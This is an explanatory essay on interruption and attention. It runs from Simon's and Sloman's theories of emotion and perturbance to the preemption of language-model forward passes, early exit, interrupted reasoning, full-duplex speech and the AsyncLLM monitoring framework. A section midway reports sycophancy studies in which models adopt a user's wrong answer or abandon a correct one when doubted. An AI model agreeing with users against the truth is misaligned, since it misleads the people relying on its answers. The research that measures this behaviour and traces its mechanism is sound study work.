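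The specification also covers the handling of interrupted work in more detail than Simon did. The nursemaid should record the details of a suspended plan so that it can resume without starting again. It should also be able to decide against resuming if circumstances have changed, for example if a baby has wandered away from the ditch by itself. If it is short of time, it should be able to send out the first few commands of an unfinished plan. It could also estimate how long it has and choose a planning method that fits, so that it is interrupted partway through less often.

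Beaudoin was still writing the program in 1991, and the paper reports no runs of it. The episode therefore illustrates how the nursemaid should behave, but it isn't evidence that a program built this way would keep the babies safe.

### Perturbance

The filter is quick because it responds only to how insistent a motive is, not to what the person has already decided. Someone can think a motive through, reject it for good reasons, and find it back in their thoughts a minute later, as insistent as before. Checking every motive against past decisions might prevent this, but it would require recognising an old motive in a new form and judging whether the old decision still held, which is the kind of thinking the filter exists to avoid.

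Perturbance is a partial or total loss of control of attention, caused by motives that keep getting through the filter. Sloman and Croucher called this state emotion. Beaudoin introduced the term "perturbance" in 1994 so that researchers could study the state without first agreeing on what "emotion" should mean. Sloman later called it "tertiary emotion".

Perturbance is a tendency, so it can be present when nothing is interrupting the person. Someone in love may get through an hour of demanding work without thinking of the other person, because the threshold is high. On Sloman's account they are still in the emotional state, since the thoughts would return if the threshold dropped. Beaudoin and colleagues add that a motive can use up some of a person's capacity, making their thinking slower or more cautious without stopping it. They count both points as differences from Simon, who identified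 emotion with the interruption itself.

Simon's persistent stimuli also cause a loss of control, but three minutes of quiet would be enough for the person trying to silence the alarm. In perturbance, the person has often tried to get that quiet by deciding to put the matter aside, and failed. The motive also interrupts whatever else they are doing, and it persists without an outside stimulus.

### Grief

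Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, used the idea to interpret what bereaved people say about their grief. In their account, an attachment to someone is a structure in the mind. Beaudoin and colleagues describe such structures as including motives that concern the person, mechanisms that generate more of these motives, rules that make the motives insistent, and plans. A death makes many of the motives impossible to satisfy, but the mechanisms keep generating them. A widow might still save up a story to tell her husband that evening.

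Wright and colleagues describe grief as a long reorganisation of the mind, in which the attachment structure reacts to the news of the death by producing repeated painful perturbances. To detach themselves, mourners have to think a great deal about the person they lost, and this can keep the perturbance going. Beaudoin and colleagues argue that the concept of perturbance fits grief better than theories that limit emotions to a few hours, because grief can last for months without being an illness.

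Wright and colleagues interpret people's reports but don't test their interpretation against a rival one. They say they don't claim that their architecture is part of the causal structure of the human mind. They also set aside the question of conscious experience.

The philosopher Dan Lloyd thought they had conceded too much there. In *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, he recalls puzzling over his response to the paper while his one-year-old daughter played with a cabinet door. He thought about how terrible it would be to lose someone, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. He recognised this as a perturbance. He also noted that mourners' reports describe experience, so a theory that explains the reports already explains some of the experience.

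Lloyd thinks the account's main omission is an explanation of the pain of grief, and he suggests an extension. Pain is a very insistent motive to get rid of its cause, but no plan can undo a death. He proposes that the pain of grief consists in having an insistent motive and no plan that could satisfy it. This is a further difference from Simon's case, where the person with the alarm does have a plan that would work. Lloyd's proposal seems incomplete as an account of pain, though, because an earworm also keeps returning when there is nothing useful to do about it, and it is usually no worse than annoying.

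Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defended leaving consciousness out. Beaudoin quotes her commentary at length in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*. Boden argues that the control aspects of emotion are at least as important as the sensations, and that bereaved people often describe their grief in terms of control. She adds that psychologists generally sideline consciousness, and are right to, because philosophers don't yet understand the concept.

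In a commentary, Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996) praised the account of how thoughts of the dead person intrude. They objected that perturbance would be too narrow a concept if it meant only a disturbance in information processing, in cognitive psychologists' usual sense of the phrase, because emotions also involve what people want. They also thought that Wright and colleagues had reduced the role of grief to cognitive reorganisation, and so neglected other functions it might have in a person's feelings and motives.

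In *Response to the Commentaries*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin accept that a single notion of information processing couldn't explain everything they used it to explain, and they expected many readers to raise the problem. The two sides may nearly agree on this point, since the architecture mainly processes motives. The objection about the role of grief is more serious, because a theory of how grief takes over attention can be correct without explaining what else grief does for people.

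### A component or a by-product

Sloman holds that designers don't need to build emotions into an intelligent agent. In a 1990 newsgroup post, Sloman credited Simon with the main idea, that an agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a world it largely can't predict, needs mechanisms that "INCIDENTALLY" can generate emotional states. To feel those states, the agent would need further mechanisms for monitoring itself.

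Sloman and Croucher compared emotion to thrashing, in which a computer with too many tasks for its resources spends its time switching between them and gets little done. Designers don't intend an operating system to thrash, and they wouldn't have to build perturbance into the nursemaid either. It could arise from signals, a filter and more problems than the nursemaid can handle.

Other researchers have built emotion into their programs directly. An early example is FEELER, a program Pfeifer described in 1982 in *A computer simulation approach to the study of emotional behavior*. In his example, FEELER is carrying out a plan to take a plane trip when the taxi to the airport gets a flat tyre. The interruption raises its arousal by an amount that depends on surprise multiplied by importance. If both are rated from 0 to 1, a surprise of 0.9 gives a product of 0.81 when importance is 0.9, but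 only 0.09 when importance is 0.1.

FEELER then applies rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". If its situation is bad and somebody who was in control caused it, FEELER generates anger at that person, with an intensity that depends on the arousal. One further rule responds to the anger by setting a goal of harming the person, another sets a goal of reconsidering the anger, and a third sets a goal of counting to ten, which diverts attention while the anger decays. Another rule generates anger at anyone else who comes along.

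FEELER covers what happens after an interruption, and Sloman's account mainly covers what happens before one. Pfeifer assumed that a flat tyre interrupts the plan, and he largely left open how the program chooses between the goals its anger produces. That anger depends on database entries and rules that refer to them, which is the sort of thing Sloman later criticised as shallow.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) proposed a more general theory of emotion as a component of the mind. When the prospects of a plan change sharply, a special signal locks the mind into one of about five modes, such as anger or anxiety, each of which favours certain kinds of action. Beaudoin and Sloman object that such changes happen all the time and few of them are emotional. People can even replan without emotion for goals that matter a great deal to them.

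Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) of IBM make the longest argument against Sloman in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*. They argue that a system without an emotion mechanism will lack something it needs. They cite evidence that brain injuries which impair emotion also impair judgement, and that people solve problems better in a good mood, a finding they say resource conflicts don't explain well.

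The brain injuries are consistent with Sloman's account. He thinks mechanisms that intelligence requires sometimes produce emotions, so damage to such a mechanism would impair both. The effect of good moods is harder for him to explain, because a good mood isn't obviously a loss of control.

Alvarado and colleagues also criticize the idea of emotion as an emergent state "with no influence on cognition". But a by-product can have large effects, as thrashing does. Beaudoin and colleagues say that perturbance has no function of its own but matters greatly to an agent because it changes how the agent deliberates.

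Their own design, Joshua Blue, is a network of concepts. Each concept has a positive or negative value, and the system has an overall value, like a mood, and a level of arousal. Concepts whose value matches the mood receive more activation. High arousal makes a concept more likely to reach consciousness and narrows the range of attention. Arousal therefore serves some of the same functions as Sloman's insistence and filter, and part of the dispute is whether to call such a mechanism emotional. Boden, who sided with Wright and colleagues, described emotions as "controlling and scheduling mechanisms", which sounds closer to the IBM view.

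The more substantial disagreement is about learning. In the nursemaid design, a programmer has to decide in advance that ditches are dangerous and how intense the signal about them should be. Alvarado and colleagues want a system to learn what matters by attaching good or bad values to its experiences, so that nobody has to foresee every case. A nursemaid with fixed rules would have no signal for a danger its designers hadn't thought of. That is a good reason to include some general measure of good and bad, although such a measure needn't be emotion in Sloman's sense.

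Alvarado and colleagues report no results from Joshua Blue, so they haven't shown that a system with these values and arousal does better than one without them. They agree with Sloman that perturbance can emerge without anyone building it in, and they expect it and the other emotions he calls tertiary to emerge from Joshua's experience.

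## Whether a single forward pass can be interrupted

Suppose the log-reading agent's network is a third of the way through a forward pass when the memory alarm goes off. Asking whether the alarm can interrupt the pass could mean any of three things:

- Can outside software halt the pass and run something else?
- Can the pass take the alarm into account once it has begun?
- Can one part of the network make another part give up the goal it is pursuing?

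Software can halt a forward pass partway, but the pass normally can't use information that arrives after it starts. There is only weak evidence that one part of a network sets aside another part's goal.

### Halting a pass from outside

*Agent.xpu* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name for running a language model on a personal computer. Some requests come from a user who is waiting for an answer, and others come from background agents whose work can wait, such as summarising news articles. Without preemption, a user's question might have to wait while the network processes a long article for a background agent.

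Most of that wait is prefill, the pass that processes the whole prompt. Agent.xpu splits prefill into kernels, routines that each run a group of consecutive operations on one of the computer's chips, often for only part of the prompt. Each prefill kernel takes less than 100 milliseconds. When a user asks a question during a background prefill, the system does the following:

1. A coordinating program, which constantly polls the queues of waiting requests, finds the question.
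2. It lets the current kernel finish.
3. It records how far the background pass has got: the layer it has reached, the partial KV cache, the output of the finished kernels and a list of the kernels still to run. The chips share one memory, which already holds the results, so the program doesn't need to copy them.
4. It runs the kernels for the user's question.
5. After the question's prefill, it resumes the background pass at the next kernel. If several passes are waiting, it starts with any that have waited too long, then prefers those closest to completion.

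Wei and colleagues tested Agent.xpu with one 3-billion-parameter model on one Intel-based computer. They compared it with Llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, which they ran on the computer's main processor. With a mix of user questions and background requests, Agent.xpu's latency for user questions (the time to the first token divided by the prompt's length) was on average 4.6 times lower, but it completed fewer background requests. With background requests alone, it could sustain 1.6 to 6.8 times Llama.cpp's request rate.

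The figure of 4.6 doesn't isolate the effect of preemption, because Agent.xpu also used faster chips and Llama.cpp had no information about which requests were urgent. A better sign that preemption works is that Agent.xpu's latency for user questions stayed constant as background requests became more frequent, while Llama.cpp's rose.

Servers have the same problem, since one long prompt can occupy a graphics processor for hundreds of milliseconds. *FlowPrefill* (Hsieh, Zong and colleagues, 2026) puts checks between the operations within a layer. When a more urgent request arrives, a scheduler sets a signal, and the running pass stops at its next check. In the paper's measurements, the urgent request waited less than 4.5 milliseconds for the pass to stop. Checking only between layers made the wait 3.5 to 4.2 times longer.

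The scheduler also estimates whether each request can still meet its deadline by subtracting the predicted processing time from the time left. This checks the inequality $L + h \le D$ with no further waiting. Requests that are already too late go to the back of the queue, so they don't delay requests that can still finish on time.

### Why the paused pass gives the same output

A pass through a network of $N$ layers is a chain of calculations. If $x_0$ stands for the input tokens, converted into numbers, then

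$$x_n = f_n(x_{n-1}), \qquad n = 1, \dots, N,$$

where $f_n$ is the calculation that layer $n$ performs. Suppose the software stops after layer 12 and saves $x_{12}$. Layer 13 then computes $f_{13}(x_{12})$, and the result is the same a millisecond later or an hour later, because neither $f_{13}$ nor $x_{12}$ depends on the time or on what the chip did meanwhile. The same reasoning applies to a pause between two kernels within a layer.

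Wei and colleagues describe the kernels as mostly having a "fixed result", but they measured speed and energy and didn't compare outputs. Outputs could differ slightly in practice, because Agent.xpu can move some kernels from one chip to another, and different chips may round numbers differently. Occasionally, that might change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. But it wouldn't give the pass any information about the user's question, which the network processes in a separate pass with its own context.

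Agent.xpu as a whole therefore has an interrupt system. Its coordinator detects an urgent request and sets aside less urgent work, which meets Simon's two requirements. The user's question delays the model's summary of the article but does not change its content, just as a program adding up a column of figures gets the same total whether or not a disk interrupts it.

If the software halted the log-reading agent's pass when the alarm went off, the pause would help the server only if something else dealt with the memory problem in the meantime.

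### New information during a pass

A pass receives its tokens at the first layer. Every later layer uses only the results of earlier layers, the KV cache and the network's fixed parameters. If the alarm goes off while layer 10 is running, it ordinarily has no way to reach layer 11.

Long prompts are a partial exception. Some software divides a prompt into chunks and runs each chunk through every layer before starting the next. Later tokens can't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software could in principle add the alarm to the end of the prompt while the network was still working on the beginning. But this amounts to running the network several times and adding the alarm between runs.

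Researchers also change passes midway on purpose. In activation patching, they copy the numbers a layer produced in one run into the same place in another run and observe how the output changes. An engineer could try to insert an alarm into a running pass this way. However, the software would first need suitable numbers, and the obvious way to get them is to run the network on the alarm, so it would usually be simpler to let the current pass finish and include the alarm in the next one.

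### One part of a network overriding another

Fixed input doesn't rule out an interruption from within. In Simon's theory, a memory can interrupt a train of thought without any new event in the outside world. Perhaps something the early layers compute could similarly stop a process in the later layers. This would count as an interruption in Simon's sense only if the process was already under way and would otherwise have continued.

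The best evidence for this comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's mistaken opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time.

To see how this happens inside a model, researchers can examine the running vector that the network keeps for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. They can convert this vector into scores for the possible answers at any layer, as if the network stopped there. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, using a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They chose questions that the model answered correctly by itself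 but got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion. The scores did not clearly favor any of the four answers until after layer 16.

Chen and colleagues then used activation patching to find when the opinion began to matter. They took the last token's vector from a run without the opinion and copied it into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time. This began to restore the correct answer from around layer 12, so the vector must already have contained something about the opinion by then. They traced this information to a small set of attention heads, components of an attention layer that each bring in information from earlier tokens. Disabling a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion.

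Early components therefore affect what later ones do. But the opinion reaches the last token's vector before the network has started to settle on an answer, so there is no answer yet for it to displace. Wang and colleagues found that when the prompt contains an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", although they describe the opinion as overriding what the model has learned. The opinion can thus lead the model to a wrong answer without interrupting the forward pass.

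Chen and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the user only expresses doubt. After the model answered correctly, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only 4 of the 10 most influential early heads were the same as when the user proposed a particular answer. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case strongly encoded the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it.

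This time, something in the network made the model drop a correct answer, but the model had finished giving that answer before the user replied. In Simon's terms, the goal of answering had already terminated by success, and the heads suppress its result. The user's doubt was also part of the new pass's input from the start, so it didn't interrupt that pass, though it may have interrupted the conversation. Chen and colleagues inferred the suppression from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and haven't tested whether larger models work the same way.

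Within one forward pass, a later component can also suppress what earlier ones predict. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, this head lowers the token's score, which stops the model from copying too confidently.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) suggests a similar conflict late in a pass. It compares a version of GPT2-XL that had learned conflicting facts with a clean version. The two models' confidence in their predictions rose at the same rate until layer 40, then diverged. The paper interprets this as a sign that the prediction forms early and the conflicting knowledge affects it only in the last few layers.

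These two cases are closer to Simon's idea, because a prediction exists before something opposes it. But the layers that made the prediction have already finished by then, so later layers can only revise their output. A pass also runs all its layers whichever prediction it ends up with, so suppressing a prediction doesn't free time for another goal, whereas an interruption in Simon's account does.

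Better evidence would be a case where a calculation normally runs from, say, layer 10 to layer 25, but something in the network stops it at layer 18 on certain inputs and the remaining layers do different work. None of these experiments tests for that, so some networks could still do it.

### Stopping early

Some networks can skip their remaining layers. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) gives a simple rule for tasks with a fixed set of answers. After each layer $n$, the software computes the probability $p_n(k)$ of each answer $k$ and returns a prediction as soon as

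$$\max_k\, p_n(k) > \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold chosen in advance. With a threshold of 0.9, a network whose best answer had a probability of 0.6 after layer 10 and 0.93 after layer 20 would stop at layer 20, if no layer in between had passed 0.9.

When a network exits early because its own task has gone well, it is satisficing, which is one of Simon's stopping rules, and the software uses the answer as usual. An interrupt would end the task to deal with something else, regardless of how well the task was going. An engineer could add an exit for urgent inputs, but it would still respond only to what was in the context when the pass began.

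Early exit may also save little computation in current models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated how many layers models could skip while losing at most 5% of their accuracy. They let the exit rule use information about the final layer's output, which a real system wouldn't have before reaching that layer. On a test of general knowledge, Llama2-7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, or about one and a half out of 32 on average. The newer Llama3-8B could skip 0.18%, and Qwen2-7B none. OpenAI's OSS-20B, an exception to the downward trend, could skip 7.26%.

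### A pass as an elementary step

A language-model agent could have an interrupt system even though a single forward pass can't respond to new events. Simon thinks people have an interrupt system, although he calls his 100-millisecond unit "indivisible", and a processor has one although it takes interrupts only between instructions. The relevant facts are how long each step lasts and what can happen before the next one.

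A pass that generates one token usually lasts no longer than Simon's step. In one test, Hsieh and colleagues set a target of 0.1 seconds between tokens for chat and 0.2 seconds for search and summarising. Each new token needs its own pass, so a system that meets these targets must run its passes at least that fast. Prefill can take much longer. Their targets for the first token ranged from 0.25 seconds, for chat with a small model, to 18 seconds, for summarising with a large one, though these include time spent queueing.

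A pass does far more than one of Simon's steps, but the deadline inequality depends only on how long the system goes without taking in new input. Suppose the server will run out of memory in 60 seconds. The agent needs 30 tokens to write a command that stops the runaway process, and the command takes 1 second to work. If each pass takes 0.1 seconds, handling the alarm takes $h = 30 \times 0.1 + 1 = 4$ seconds. If the alarm arrives just after a pass has begun, the agent waits $L = 0.1$ seconds for the next pass and finishes in 4.1 seconds.

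If the alarm could interrupt the pass immediately, the agent would finish in 4.0 seconds. The difference would matter only if the deadline fell between 4.0 and 4.1 seconds. With an earlier deadline, the agent would be too slow even without the wait, because writing the command takes too long.

But if a long prefill had 18 seconds left when an alarm arrived, the agent would finish handling the alarm after 22 seconds, which would meet a 60-second deadline but not a 20-second one. To meet the shorter deadline, the software could halt the prefill and handle the alarm in separate, shorter passes, as Agent.xpu does with a user's question. Intel's processors allow interrupts partway through a long block copy for the same reason.

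These calculations assume that the software checks for new events after every pass. If it checks only when the model finishes a train of thought, $L$ is the length of the whole train of thought, and the length of a single pass hardly matters.

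## Noticing new events while text is being generated

Simon allowed the noticing process to share one serial processor with the main task, provided that the processor switched between them fast enough. A language model's generation loop looks like a processor of that kind. When a forward pass ends, the loop starts another, usually within a tenth of a second. Each pass computes the next token from the whole context, so at every token the model has a chance to respond to something in the context that matters more than its current task.

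Each pass of the generation loop both continues the work and watches for new events, whereas two programs sharing a processor take turns. The pass outputs only one token, so if the context contains an alarm, the model responds only when some pass produces a token that begins a response, such as "Wait". A processor that checks for a pending signal always finds it, but the model produces such a token only with some probability. If each token independently has a 1% chance of turning the text towards the alarm, the chance that this has happened after 100 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If the chance per token is 0.1%, the chance after 100 tokens is about 10%.

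In an ordinary loop, only the model's own text changes the context during a train of thought, so the loop cannot detect an alarm outside the context.

Even without new input, an agent can still be interrupted in the way that Simon traced to associations in memory. Suppose the log-reading agent writes that the disk was 91% full on Tuesday, and its instructions mention a large backup at midnight. It might then leave the log to deal with the backup.

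### Models that break off their own text

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models would stop partway through an answer that had gone wrong. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they pushed it off topic by adding a vector for an unrelated subject to its internal activations at every token. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt.

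In one steered answer, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. This model restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models improved their answers by restarting less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart.

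In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening as if the model had written it. The model restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model, so the text alone was enough to trigger restarts. This suggests that restarts are mainly a response to what the model has written, rather than to the disturbance inside the network.

A restart meets Simon's second requirement because it sets the off-topic passage aside. Noticing is much weaker, because only 7.4% of steered answers contained a restart. Adding an instruction to stop and return to the question after drifting off topic raised that rate to 31.7%, and about half of the restarts still helped. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the instruction may simply make restart phrases more likely.

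Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, often produce phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for real changes of strategy in more than a million reasoning traces. They first filtered the traces by cue words, then had GPT-4o judge each remaining one. About 6.3% of the traces contained such a change.

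For d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, traces with a change were right 2.6% of the time, and traces without one were right 16.4% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the harm because more than four-fifths of the traces with a change came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. On mathematics problems alone, the figures were 14% and 33%, still a large gap. A change may also be a sign that a problem is hard, and when they compared traces on the same problem, the gap fell to about 8 points.

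They then had the model try each problem again with an added instruction to reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. The model could therefore benefit from a prompt to reconsider, but rarely reconsidered at a useful moment without one.

Other counts of self-interruption are much higher, and the rate depends heavily on the model and the definition. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that, at one of its middle thresholds for backtracking, at least 93% of correct traces and nearly all wrong traces on problems from a mathematics contest backtracked. On the 2024 problems, the first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason in vectors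 instead of words, where a search for cue words would find nothing. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently to another. The model was more accurate in these cases than in the rest.

Most of these changes replace one method with another for the same problem. They are closer to discouragement, one of Simon's rules for ending a routine that isn't working, than to interruption by an urgent new goal.

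### Interruptions injected into the reasoning

Software can also stop generation between two tokens, insert new text and let the model continue. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics and programming problems in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They let a model finish its reasoning once, cut the trace between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted an interruption and had the model continue. Their main results cover three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

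One kind of interruption forced the model to end its reasoning and answer. Accuracy was generally higher when this happened later. On harder problems, interrupting early made the final answers up to ten times longer, because the models still pursued the goal of solving the problem and continued reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in code comments.

A milder interruption was a request to hurry. On harder problems, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

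The third kind corrected the problem itself. In one example, the original statement gave scores from 0 to $y$, and the inserted text changed the lower bound to 1. Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when corrections came late. Although their instructions had told them to expect updates, models often repeated the correction, pointed out that it contradicted the original statement, and went on reasoning from the original.

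Wu and colleagues added a few sentences in the model's own voice stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems, but not on contest problems or programming. Some doubt is reasonable, since a model that accepted any text inserted into its reasoning would be easy to mislead.

In these experiments, the model didn't have to notice new events because the software stopped the loop and put them in the context. The model still had to set its old work aside, and the failures occurred at this step. Training may be part of the reason. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that in conventional reasoning training, the environment doesn't change until the model acts, so models get little practice with information that arrives while they are reasoning. The largest of the three main models had about 24 billion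 parameters, and Wu and colleagues couldn't run the same test on closed models because those models' interfaces didn't accept input during reasoning.

### Listening while speaking

Developers of voice assistants met this problem early because people often interrupt each other. Older systems ran separate programs in sequence to detect speech, transcribe it, write a reply with a language model and read the reply aloud. By 2013, researchers were already working on detecting when users break in. A full-duplex model, such as one that Défossez and colleagues described in 2024, can hear and speak at the same time. At each step, some of these models process a little of the user's speech and produce a little of their own, which may be silence. Even so, *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey, found that most speech models still took turns.

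Noticing the user requires both hearing a sound and judging whether it calls for a response. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) tests whether a model stops to answer when the user breaks in with a question and carries on when the user only murmurs "uh-huh". *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) counts an interruption as handled successfully only if the model falls silent within two seconds of the user breaking in, stays silent until the user finishes, and then speaks again.

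A full-duplex model that passes such tests meets both of Simon's requirements for speech. Resuming after an interruption is harder. A processor saves the exact address where it stopped, but a model generates text ahead of the sound. It might have written seven steps of a recipe when the user, who has heard three, asks it to repeat the last one. In *What Did I Just Say?*, Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026) also feed the speech that the user has actually heard back into the model. Their models were better than other full-duplex models at responding consistently with the last item the user had heard.

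### Event probes, paired threads and asynchronous tools

An event probe is a quick check on each piece of incoming data that determines whether it needs slower processing. Video systems need one because a model usually can't process every frame in real time. In 2025, several groups trained small networks as event probes. A probe meets only the noticing requirement, so another component has to act on its result.

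*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) presents an agent that shares time in a way very close to Simon's description. The environment advances in fixed steps. A planning thread reasons throughout each step, and a reactive thread starts near the end of the step and uses the plan so far to choose an action. Giving the reactive thread more time makes it more adaptable but leaves it less of the plan to use. The agent goes at most about one step without checking for new events. The reactive thread can change the agent's action, but the planning thread continues its own reasoning, so the agent abandons actions more readily than lines of reasoning.

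Ginart and colleagues and Gim and colleagues both explored asynchronous tool calls in 2024. These calls let a model continue generating while a tool runs, and the software adds the result to the context when it is ready. An hour-long tool call no longer blocks the loop. But the agent still receives only the results of tools it has called, so a warning about anything else would need another route into the context.

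### AsyncLLM

Yakushev and colleagues designed AsyncLLM, a software framework from September 2026, to combine these patterns without training a new model for each application. (It is different from AsyncLM, Gim and colleagues' 2024 system.) A developer writes an agent as a set of coroutines, which are functions that can pause while they wait and let others run. Several coroutines can run the same language model at once, each generating its own text.

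Each coroutine writes the model's stored state for its tokens into a cache block. A view is an ordered list of the blocks a coroutine can read. Suppose one coroutine thinks and another writes a running summary. The writer's view contains the prompt, the thinker's block and its own, so each new word of the summary can depend on thoughts from a moment ago. The thinker's view leaves out the summary, which it doesn't need. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same people, used a fixed version of this scheme with one block each for the input, the thinking and the response.

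Sharing blocks is tricky because the same block can sit at different positions in different views, and attention depends on position. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. Let $\rho(x, p)$ be the vector $x$ rotated for position $p$. If a block starts at position $\Delta$ in some view, then for a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ within the block,

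$$\langle \rho(q, i),\ \rho(k, j + \Delta) \rangle = \langle \rho(q, i - \Delta),\ \rho(k, j) \rangle .$$

Only the distance between the two tokens matters, so the software can leave the stored keys unchanged and rotate the new query differently for each block.

Layers that keep a single matrix $S$ need another method. Each token multiplies $S$ by one matrix and adds another. If one token contributes the pair $(A, B)$ and the next contributes $(C, D)$, the two together turn $S$ into

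$$(SA + B)\,C + D = S\,(AC) + (BC + D),$$

which has the same form as a single update, with the pair $(AC,\ BC + D)$. A block of any length therefore reduces to one pair, and two neighbouring blocks combine by the same rule. With ordinary numbers in place of matrices, the pairs $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0.5, 4)$ combine to $(0.25, 5)$ in that order and $(0.25, 4)$ in the other. The software can rearrange blocks with a few multiplications, without running their tokens through the network again.

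If two coroutines write while using each other's blocks, the result doesn't match any run that generated the tokens one after another. Yakushev and colleagues say, based on experiments, that the model can still make sense of it.

Coroutines coordinate through event signals. One waits for an event and another sets it, for example when a paragraph is finished. The engine processes tokens from all active coroutines together and cuts long inputs into chunks, so a quick reaction doesn't have to wait for a long document. Watching for events doesn't slow generation much. With a 35-billion-parameter model, one coroutine generated 96 tokens per second and two generated 169 between them, so each ran about 12% slower than it would alone.

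### A memory leak, step by step

Yakushev and colleagues used nearly the same design for monitoring system logs as for watching video. Suppose such an agent watches a server whose memory use begins to climb:

1. Ordinary software cuts the incoming log into chunks of at most one second or 1,024 characters, keeping at least one line in each.
2. For each chunk, an event probe runs the model for a single pass on a prepared question about whether the chunk contains something worth investigating. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" give the answer.
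3. The probe compares a running average of its answers with a threshold, so that one odd chunk doesn't trigger it.
4. Memory use starts to climb, and after a few chunks the average passes the threshold. The software gives the new chunk to the thinker, a coroutine that has been reasoning about an earlier slowdown.
5. The thinker's next tokens can draw on the new chunk. It works out that memory is growing although traffic is steady, which suggests a leak.
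6. A second probe checks the thinker's text for new findings. It finds one and activates the writer.
7. The writer reports the leak in a sentence or two, and the thinker goes on reasoning.

The averaging in step 3 lengthens the longest unchecked stretch. Suppose the new average is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the latest probability, and the threshold is 0.5. If the probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 when the leak begins, the average goes from 0.05 to 0.23, 0.37, 0.49 and then 0.58. The probe triggers on the fourth chunk, up to four seconds after the leak begins, which is soon enough if the server has a minute left. The threshold also acts partly like Sloman's attention filter, with the same risk of keeping out something important.

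### Results and limits

The monitoring test had 34 tasks in which an agent had to detect problems such as memory leaks from a stream of logs. Yakushev and colleagues compared AsyncLLM with three sequential agents that used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

| Agent | Tasks solved (of 34) | Forward passes | Share of log before answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential, answers at the end | 21 | 8,452 | 100% |
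| Sequential, may answer early | 16 | 6,641 | 59% |
| Sequential, may skip chunks | 9 | 3,686 | 66% |
| AsyncLLM | 19 | 3,837 | 55% |

AsyncLLM answered after about half of the log and solved nearly as many tasks as the agent that waited for all of it. With so few tasks, the gaps of two or three tasks between the better agents could easily be chance. The number of passes understates the computation because a pass that handles tokens for several coroutines counts once. AsyncLLM had about two coroutines active on average, so it reduced time more than it reduced computation.

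These agents had instructions to consider only resource problems and to keep their reasoning short. Without these instructions, the model spent so long on unrelated issues that it fell behind the log, and accuracy dropped below 10%. Either the probe had let too much through or the thinker had spent too long on what it received.

In a test of football commentary, the system had to pick out the moments worth describing. The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random moment with an event above a random one without, so guessing would give 0.5. AsyncLLM with a 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.68, and Mage-VL, which was trained specifically for streaming video, scored 0.56. Mage-VL's results on other measures varied widely with its settings, which Yakushev and colleagues had to choose themselves. On a data-centre graphics processor, the 9-billion-parameter version handled 4.4 seconds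 of video per second, so it could keep up with a live stream.

Yakushev and colleagues also had agents play two scenarios based on the video game *Doom*. A background thinker chose a course of action, such as turning towards the nearest enemy, while a faster coroutine picked the move for each frame. Over 100 episodes per scenario, this agent reacted much faster than one that reasoned before each move, while keeping the benefit of reasoning. They present this as a basic capability, not a strong result for these games. When they let the model write its own coroutines, it did well at first in one scenario and poorly in the other, and they describe this ability as "not yet reliable".

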